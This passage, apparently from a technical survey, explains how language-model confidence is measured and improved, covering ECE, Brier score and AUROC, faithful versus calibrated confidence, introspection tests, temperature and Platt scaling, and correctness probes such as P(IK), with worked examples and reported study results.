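# Recalibrating language models and training them to state calibrated confidence

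## Calibrated confidence and honest confidence

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then put it through post-training, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. People who use the assistant want to know how far to trust each answer, but the answer's tone, or a percentage attached to it, is often a poor guide. Post-training seems to be part of the reason. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points to growing evidence that models have well-calibrated signals of uncertainty after their first training, but that post-training degrades these signals and leaves the models overconfident.

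Post-training usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on example answers for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's comparisons which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses an automatic check, which typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this reward a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer earns as little as a wrong answer.

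Researchers have tried four remedies for miscalibration: rescaling the model's probabilities, training a separate classifier to predict which answers are correct, fine-tuning the model on its own measured accuracy, and using reinforcement learning that rewards accurate probabilities. Each can improve calibration, but most of the usual measurements cannot show whether the improved confidence estimates reflect the model's own state of knowledge or only match the success rates it encountered in training.

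### Where a confidence comes from

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. A researcher can estimate the model's confidence in that answer from its token probabilities, a number it writes, or its internal activity.

The token probabilities are already there, because the model computed them in order to produce the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, combine them by taking the geometric mean over the tokens of the answer, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes out as text, usually because the prompt asks for a best guess and the chance that it is right. The third option is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to an output. *Future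 Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the common linear form:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at one layer, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on answers already marked right or wrong.

These readings depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, for five open models on four question-answering datasets. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too. Verbalized confidence also depends on how the model is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for confidence in three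 formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. No pair of formats correlated above 0.25. On the numerical scale, the models wrote 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in about a quarter of those cases when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.7 points on average and passing earns none, so passing is inconsistent with the confidence they stated.

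### Four measures

Let a model give $N$ answers. Answer $i$ carries confidence $q_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if confidence agrees with the frequency of being right: of the answers that carry 70%, 70% are correct. In symbols,

$$P(y = 1 \mid q = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this ideal. One sorts the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, often ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

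$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score works answer by answer, without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one.

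Discrimination is the capacity to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the level of the numbers. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer, with confidence $q^{+}$, outranks a randomly chosen wrong one, with confidence $q^{-}$, where ties count half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(q^{+} > q^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(q^{+} = q^{-})$$

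A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

### One hundred questions

Three models answer the same 100 questions and differ only in their confidences. Each gets 60 right, with 45 correct answers on the first 50 questions and 15 on the other 50.

| Model | Confidence on the first 50 | Confidence on the other 50 | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
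| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Model A assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its confidence is useless for choosing between two answers, because both always get the same score. Yona and colleagues use the same constant 0.6 to show that a perfectly calibrated model may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. Model B is equally well calibrated, with 45 of 50 answers correct at 0.9 confidence and 15 of 50 at 0.3, but a user who keeps only its high-confidence answers gets 90% of them right.

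Model C ranks the questions in the same order as Model B, so their AUROC is the same. But its confidence is 0.09 too high on the first half of the questions and 0.5 too high on the second, an average gap of 0.295. Its Brier score is even worse than Model A's.

An old result from weather forecasting, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models, splits the Brier score into parts that explain the table:

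$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The Brier score is uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for all three models. Reliability is the squared calibration error, and resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence groups. Model A has zero reliability and zero resolution, so its score is 0.24. Model B has a resolution of 0.09, which lowers its score to 0.15. Model C has the same resolution, but its reliability term of 0.129 raises its score to 0.279. Anyone who knows Model C's record can correct this by reading 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.8 as 0.3, which makes it equivalent to Model B. Model A can't be improved this way because it states the same confidence for every answer.

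Real models show similar results. Damani and colleagues measured confidence in several ways from a single RLVR-trained model, which answered 63% of a set of multi-step factual questions correctly. Its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would have received by stating 100% every time. The probability of its answer tokens gave results like Model C's, with an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A linear probe looks like a large success on ECE alone, which it reduced to 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55. Its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 that a constant confidence of 0.63 would have scored.

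Ghosh and colleagues found ECE misleading in the same direction. The models answered 28% of 842 questions correctly. Their verbalized confidence had about half the ECE of a score based on agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), but it also had half the resolution and a worse Brier score. The verbalized numbers looked calibrated because they stayed close to the models' average accuracy.

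Discrimination matters most for filtering out errors. Yona and colleagues review AUROC values for factual question answering and find them mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers.

### Matching the truth or reporting one's own certainty

All four measures compare confidence with whether the answer is correct. People also call a speaker honest if he states a belief as firmly as he holds it, even if the belief is false. The corresponding property of a model is faithful confidence, which means that its stated confidence matches its internal or behavioural certainty, whether or not the answer is correct.

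To measure it one needs an estimate of that certainty. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, sample further responses to the same question and have another model judge whether each contradicts the original claim. The share that does not contradict it is the intrinsic confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) then scores a response that makes $N$ claims by the average distance between how decisively the response puts each claim, $\text{dec}(A_n)$, and the intrinsic confidence in it:

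$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula.

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks it for the capital of Australia. Its intrinsic confidence is 1 but its answer is wrong, so no stated confidence can score well on both faithfulness and the Brier penalty. If it writes "100% sure", it is perfectly faithful ($F = 1$) but incurs the largest possible Brier penalty, also 1. If it writes "5%", the Brier penalty shrinks to 0.0025, but the faithfulness score falls to 0.05.

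On multiple-choice questions one can compute the two targets exactly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, define accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and output consistency as

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. If a model puts 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of three others, its accuracy is 0.01 and its output consistency is 0.88. A confidence score could be aiming at either value, and on questions that the model answers well the two are nearly the same, so an ordinary test set may not reveal which one it follows.

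Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so how low a calibrated confidence in "Sydney" should be depends on what distinguishes that question from others. Suppose a model is asked a hundred questions repeatedly, never changes its answer to any of them, and is right on eighty. A confidence of 0.8 on every answer is calibrated, although it is much too high for the twenty persistent errors. A score can be lower for those twenty without being too low for the rest only if it uses something that distinguishes them.

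Yona and colleagues argue for faithfulness partly because it is feasible. A model cannot know every obscure fact, but its own certainty is a quantity inside the system, and turning an internal 0.6 into a suitable hedge requires no knowledge of the world. They add that a faithful number has a definite behavioural meaning, because it indicates whether the model would give the same answer again. The Sydney case shows the drawback. Somebody checking a drug dose wants to know whether the figure is right, and a faithful report of a false belief gives no protection. Yona and colleagues accept this. They still count such an error as a hallucination and expect only better knowledge to remove it.

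"The model's own certainty" may not be one thing. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, raw verbalized confidence had almost no correlation with the probe and sampling signals (0.086 when pooled), and those two signals agreed with each other only moderately. Anyone who claims that a model's stated confidence is faithful therefore has to specify which signal it is supposed to match.

### Four tests of a self-report

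Training can produce a plausible confidence without any self-report. A model might learn that it gets about 90% of geography questions and 30% of chemistry questions right, and then write 0.9 or 0.3 according to the subject. Its numbers would be calibrated and would reproduce Model B's row in the table. Four tests help to distinguish confidence based on the subject from a report on the particular answer.

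**Does the number separate right from wrong answers within a topic?** The model just described has an AUROC of 0.81 on the mixed set but exactly 0.5 within geography and within chemistry. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, show the same problem within single questions. They imagine ten responses to an easy question, nine of them right and all scored 1, and ten to a hard question, one of them right and all scored 0. The AUROC is 0.9 when the responses are pooled but 0.5 within each question. They also tested five reasoning models with four scores based on token probabilities. Every combination of model and score was better at identifying the questions a model tends to get right than at identifying the right response to a given question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that an estimator that outputs only the difficulty of the question, without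 looking at the answer, can do well on both calibration and discrimination.

Verbalized confidence can sometimes distinguish right from wrong answers even when questions are equally difficult. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts only on questions with identical difficulty scores, and verbalized confidence still reached an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. Grouping questions by broad subject is a weaker control for difficulty. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured 33 models in six subject areas and found almost no correlation (0.01 within models) between a model's accuracy in an area and how well its confidence separated right from wrong answers there. However, the median combination of model and area contained only 20 errors, so the individual values are noisy.

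If a model's stated confidence reflects its own certainty, it should carry over to new domains, whereas a success rate learned on one subject need not hold on another. Liu and Cohan ran a version of this test on hedging phrases. For each phrase, such as "I think", they computed the model's average intrinsic confidence when it used the phrase on one dataset, then used that average to predict its confidence when it used the phrase elsewhere. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. However, good transfer doesn't prove that a model is reporting its own certainty. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, and such a shortcut could work in many domains.

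If an outside observer can predict the model's errors from the question as well as the model's stated confidence does, then that confidence contains no privileged knowledge, meaning information about correctness that the model's internal state holds and an outsider cannot recover. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on him while he slept, and correctly says he has a fever. He has learned something about himself, but anyone in the room could have learned it the same way. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

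The outside predictor used for comparison can be very simple. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on early layers to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. In 9 of 11 model-and-dataset combinations for factual recall, a classifier that used only word statistics of the question did at least as well as these probes. The probe on the best layer beat the classifier in all 11, but choosing the best of 21 layers inflates the probe's measured performance. When the outside predictor is another language model, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that a model may predict its own outputs better than the other's merely because the two had different training data or built-in tendencies, so a fair comparison requires two closely similar models.

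In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) uses "grounding" for the requirement that a model's description of its internal state depend causally on that state. A model that says it is a transformer-based language model is right, but it may say so only because it learned to in training. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise requires a causal connection between the internal state and the content of the report. To test for this connection, researchers must change the internal state and check whether the report changes. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered and swapped hidden states and traced verbalized confidence back to a representation that forms around the answer, before the model writes any number.

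Everything a language model outputs depends on its hidden states in some way, so the intervention has to target the state that carries the certainty. Even then, a positive result may not show that the model monitors its own state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a rule that prints a warning about altered activations whenever the size of an internal vector passes a threshold. The rule would detect tampering reliably and through a direct causal path, but they would not describe it as monitoring its own state.

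## Rescaling confidence with a temperature

The cheapest remedy leaves the model untouched and corrects its probabilities afterwards. A language model gives every candidate for the next token a raw score, the logit. It converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Temperature scaling adds one step before this conversion, which is to divide every logit by the same positive number $T$. If $z_j$ is the logit of option $j$, its probability becomes

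$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and the model gives them logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. With $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. With $T = 2$ they are 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but the order of the options never changes. A model that always picks its top option therefore gives the same answers at every temperature, with the same accuracy. (Developers also use a temperature to make generated text more or less random, and there it does change what the model writes. For calibration they apply $T$ only to the probability they report.)

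To choose $T$, one needs held-out questions, which means questions with known answers that the model did not see in training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the 2017 paper that gave the method its name, proposed taking the $T$ with the lowest log loss on them. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) spells out the calculation, which in its averaged form is

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$$

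where $p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$ is the probability that the rescaled model gives to the right answer $y_i$ of question $x_i$. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it is much harsher on confident errors. Putting 0.99 on the right answer costs 0.01, while putting 0.99 on a wrong one costs at least 4.6. If the model is often wrong at 0.99, raising $T$ lowers the loss, up to the point where flattening costs more on the correct answers than it saves on the errors. At that point the right answers have, on average, exactly the logit that the model's own probabilities imply they should have.

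### From image classifiers to assistants

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied image and document classifiers. They compared LeNet, a small early network, with ResNet, a much deeper one. ResNet was more accurate, but only LeNet's confidence matched its accuracy. They found that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the corrections they tried and, to their surprise, often the most effective.

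In language models, miscalibration seems to come from post-training. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) as evidence that RLHF is responsible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had already found the same problem in Anthropic's models. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that listed the options by letter. After RLHF their calibration looked very poor, but the same temperature of 2.5 mostly fixed it on three separate evaluations.

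A single temperature can correct calibration if RLHF acts roughly like a change of temperature. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the outputs that earn the most reward. If it multiplies all the logits by about the same factor, dividing by that factor reverses the change. An earlier test of gender bias also suggested this, because the RLHF models scored much like a base model (one without post-training) run at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues called their result a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

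More recent measurements are less encouraging, at least for verbalized confidence. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without post-training. Its stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.57 on two sets of multi-step factual questions. After RLVR on such questions, the ECE was 0.56 on those two sets and had risen from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other test sets. On questions that three differently trained models all got right or all got wrong, the RLVR model stated an average confidence of 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

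### One number for Model C

A verbalized confidence comes without logits, because the model writes only the finished number. Luo and colleagues treat it as a choice between two options, "correct" with probability $q$ and "incorrect" with probability $1-q$. The temperature then divides the log-odds:

$$q_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

This is the same as raising the odds $q/(1-q)$ to the power $1/T$.

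Model C from the earlier example would be calibrated if its 0.99 became 0.9 and its 0.8 became 0.3. Moving 0.99 to 0.9 means changing the odds from 99 to 9, which needs $T = \log 99 / \log 9$, or about 2.1. The same temperature moves 0.8 only to 0.66, and no temperature can move it to 0.3. A higher temperature would bring it closer to 0.5 but never below, since a confidence of 0.5 has odds of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1.

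Fitting $T$ to all hundred answers by log loss gives a compromise value of about 3.2, which changes the two confidences to 0.81 and 0.61. ECE falls from 0.295 to 0.20 and the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.20, but Model C is now underconfident on the first fifty questions and still much too confident on the rest.

Platt scaling, the older method from which temperature scaling derives, adds an offset:

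$$q' = \sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{q}{1-q} + b\right)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with $b = 0$, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Platt scaling can map 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.3 exactly, with $a \approx 0.95$ and $b \approx -2.16$. Because $a$ is close to 1, almost all of the correction comes from the offset $b$. Model C's log-odds were about the right distance apart but too high.

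Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function to the held-out outcomes by minimizing squared error, instead of using a fixed formula. For Model C, it would map the two confidence values to their observed accuracies, 0.9 and 0.3. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but with few labelled answers it also fits noise, so it needs more data than a method with one or two parameters.

### Why the ranking stays the same

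Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function of the confidence. For a right answer with confidence $q^{+}$ and a wrong one with confidence $q^{-}$,

$$g(q^{+}) > g(q^{-}) \iff q^{+} > q^{-}$$

and two equal confidences stay equal. AUROC depends only on these comparisons between right and wrong answers, so it has the same value before and after the change. This covers temperature scaling of a stated confidence at every $T$, and Platt scaling whenever $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring values into one step, which creates ties and may shift AUROC a little, but it can never reverse a pair.

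Model C keeps its AUROC of 0.81 through all of these corrections, and Model A stays at 0.5.

The RLVR model that Luo and colleagues tested on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, was not much better than Model A at separating right answers from wrong ones. They wanted a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of a model's answers would be right, so that it could pass the other questions to a human. The models they compared got between 57% and 59% of all the questions right. No threshold worked for the RLVR model, since even its most confident answers were right only 66.6% of the time. Its stated confidences ran from 0.5 to 1.0, and a fitted temperature of about 47.9 narrowed this range to roughly 0.50 to 0.62. By the formula above, even a stated 0.99 becomes 0.52. The most confident answers are the same ones as before, so they are still 66.6% right and no threshold reaches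 75%, although the new confidences look suitably modest for a model with this accuracy.

The proof applies only when each answer has a single confidence value. When a temperature is applied to the logits of several options, its effect on the top option also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose a model puts 0.75 on its top option for one question and divides the rest evenly among three others. On a second question, it puts 0.70 on its top option and 0.30 on a single rival. At $T = 2$, the first confidence drops to 0.50 and the second only to 0.60, which reverses their order. Rescaling logits can therefore raise or lower AUROC, but this is a side effect, because the fit uses no information beyond the logits.

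### A temperature fitted on other questions

A fitted temperature corrects the overconfidence that the model showed on the held-out questions, which may differ from its overconfidence elsewhere. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on four open post-trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions mostly from science, medicine and school or professional examinations. The calibration data came either from the same collection as the test questions or from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The last column of the table shows the paper's own method, CALM, also with Alpaca. All values are ECE.

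| Model | No correction | Temperature, same collection | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

A single temperature fitted on matched data lowers the average ECE over the four models from 0.17 to 0.04. A temperature fitted on Alpaca leaves the average at 0.17, with two models improving and two becoming worse than with no correction. A developer who knows what questions an assistant will face can fit a temperature for them, but a general assistant gets questions of every kind and has to use the same temperature for all of them.

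CALM tries to get around this by changing the model. It replaces the single shared temperature with a separate multiplier and offset for each token in the vocabulary, and it nests one optimisation step inside another. The inner step fine-tunes the model's weights for low log loss on the training answers, given the current multipliers and offsets. The outer step adjusts the multipliers and offsets so that the resulting model spreads its probability as widely as possible on held-out inputs. This step needs no correct answers, so it has no labels to overfit. The inner step keeps the model from spreading its probability evenly over everything.

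With Alpaca as training data, CALM lowered the ECE of all four models. In a test with free-form answers, where Jin and colleagues trained on one set of factual questions and tested on another, it reduced the models' average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067. But CALM can also lower accuracy, which temperature scaling never does. On the multiple-choice questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's from 66.8% to 64.5%. When matched data was available, the plain temperature beat CALM on every model, by a wide margin on Llama (0.022 against 0.175) and Mistral (0.056 against 0.253). CALM's outer objective can also only spread probabilities out, which suits overconfident models, as post-trained models usually are, but would make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

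### Temperatures that depend on the input

Xie and colleagues had earlier kept the model fixed and varied the temperature. They argue that a single temperature fits language badly because only a small share of the tokens in a response carry an answer or a fact, and the others dominate the fit. Their adaptive temperature scaling adds a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each token from the model's last hidden state. They trained it on general instructions, with a target that put all the probability on the model's top token when that token was right and spread it evenly over the whole vocabulary when it was wrong. All the logits for a given token still share one temperature, so the scaling doesn't change which token is most likely.

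On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat was 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with a single temperature and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the three figures were 0.507, 0.492 and 0.197. The gain was sometimes small, as with Qwen-7b-Chat on TriviaQA, where ECE fell only from 0.272 to 0.254.

Since the temperature now differs from question to question, the proof about ranking no longer applies, and the method could improve discrimination or harm it. Xie and colleagues report no AUROC, but their Brier scores give some indication. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7b-Chat was right 32% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.32 would have scored 0.22. The adaptive temperatures scored 0.26, which was much better than the original 0.48 but still worse than the constant. On MMLU they did slightly better than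 a constant (0.227 against 0.249). For the larger Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, the single and adaptive temperatures reached almost the same ECE, 0.065 and 0.061, but their Brier scores were 0.185 and 0.200. With calibration about equal, the worse Brier score suggests that the adaptive version separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Much of its benefit seems to have come from lowering confidence overall, by a better-chosen amount than a single temperature could.

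Letting the correction depend on the question can still help. A model might state 0.7 on every history and chemistry question but get 90% of the history questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right. If there are equally many of both, its overall calibration is perfect. A temperature fitted to the mixture would stay near 1, and Platt scaling or isotonic regression would do no better, because any function of the stated confidence maps 0.7 to the same value for both subjects.

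Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for such groups without deciding in advance what they would be. For an input $x$ with confidence $f(x)$ and outcome $Y$, they define the local miscalibration as

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

which is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. A single outcome says little about $\delta(x)$, so they average over neighbours. They train a network to place inputs close together when the model's confidence errs in the same direction on them, and a penalty keeps the network from isolating each input in a neighbourhood of its own. The correction for a new question then comes from the average error of the training questions around it.

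Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied this to twelve base models on three sets of examination questions and one set of human preferences between responses. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, calibration error in the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. The worse region held 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both lowered the overall error, but they often worsened calibration in regions where it had been good. The correction from neighbouring questions lowered the error in the overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening calibration elsewhere. They chose base models because their confidences spread over a wider range, so the size of the effect in post-trained assistants is still unknown. In several model families, the effect grew with model size.

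Rescaling works best for a model like the one Kadavath and colleagues recalibrated, whose confidences ranked answers sensibly but were too extreme by a similar amount on every test. The right amount of rescaling may differ on new kinds of question. If right and wrong answers have the same confidence, as they nearly did on MedQA, rescaling cannot separate them, and the information needed to do so has to come from the question or the model's hidden states.

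## Probes and classifiers that predict correctness

To build a probe, a researcher first has the model answer a few thousand questions with known answers. The researcher marks each response right or wrong, either by comparing strings or by asking a second language model whether the response means the same as the reference. The researcher then chooses a token, often the last one, and a layer, and trains a logistic regression on the hidden states from that position to predict these marks. The regression has the form $\sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$ given earlier, with one weight for each number in the hidden state, so it may have several thousand weights. For a new answer, the researcher applies the formula to the hidden state from the same token and layer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. Training the probe doesn't change the language model's weights.

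The fit minimizes log loss, so a response costs $-\log p$ if it is right and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is wrong. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i) = 0$$

The probe's average probability on the training answers then equals the share that are right, which removes overall overconfidence whatever the hidden states contain. If they contained nothing about correctness, the best fit would be $w = 0$ and every answer would get the same probability, as with Model A. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a probe has detected anything about correctness. The linear probe that Damani and colleagues tested had a low ECE, but its discrimination was close to chance.

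Unlike temperature scaling, a probe can change how answers rank by confidence. Two answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 have different hidden states, so a probe can assign one a confidence of 0.8 and the other 0.4.

Developers can build a more powerful classifier by fine-tuning a copy of the language model to grade the original's answers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this practical by training only small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Fine-tuning lets the copy's hidden states adapt to grading, whereas a probe uses the original model's hidden states unchanged.

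A classifier that runs after the model has answered can use the answer, while one that runs beforehand has only the question and so gives the same number to every answer the model might produce. Running it beforehand can save computation, because a hard question can be sent to a search tool before the model generates an answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tries to get some of the benefit of seeing the answer without waiting for it. It trains a probe on hidden states from after the answer, then trains a second predictor to reproduce the probe's probabilities from hidden states before the answer. The second predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration.

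### P(True) and P(IK)

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested predictions of correctness made before and after a model answers, mostly using models without post-training, with up to 52 billion parameters. For predictions made afterwards, they showed a model its own answer to a question and asked whether it was true or false. The probability that the model gives to "True" is called P(True). P(True) needs no training, but without worked examples in the prompt it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples, the largest model was reasonably calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped further on short-answer tasks, but less on code and mathematical word problems. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller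 models than their own.

The model predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know", before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so that log loss pushed the prediction towards two thirds. They added a new output to the model for P(IK) and fine-tuned the whole model with it, so P(IK) comes from a fine-tuned classifier, not a probe on frozen states.

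One classifier was trained only on trivia questions, and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and short Python functions. Neither was trained on the mathematical word problems. For the scores below, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
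|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The classifier trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was poor for such a good ranking, which suggests that its probabilities were too high or too low overall. Rescaling them using some arithmetic questions could have corrected much of that. On story completion, the classifier gave low probabilities to nearly everything and barely separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Training on a wider range of tasks helped even on the word problems, though it made the classifier overconfident there instead of underconfident.

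P(IK) also responded to text that was not in the classifier's training data. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Hints that led towards the solution of a word problem raised P(IK) more than misleading hints, which also raised it somewhat.

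### How many graded answers it takes

Labels are expensive when only an expert can grade the answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, measured how many labels a classifier needs. They drew about 20,000 training questions from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, in the usual multiple-choice form and in a version where the model writes the answer. They compared a small network on frozen hidden states, a LoRA classifier, and a LoRA classifier that answers a written question about whether the proposed answer is correct.

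Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat prompting and sampling methods, and was almost as useful as training on the full 20,000. Returns diminished after about 5,000. The frozen probe also beat the simpler methods on multiple-choice questions, but good performance on written answers required both LoRA and the written question. When trained on multiple-choice questions, that combination did better on written answers than a frozen probe trained on written answers directly.

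The training penalized differences between the copy's predictions and the original model's. Averaged over six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, ECE was 0.299 without the penalty and 0.108 with it, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716. Kapoor and colleagues also fitted a temperature to their classifiers on 2,000 held-out answers, so even a classifier trained on correctness can need rescaling. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures the ECE of its probes before and after Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

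### A probe on a forecasting model

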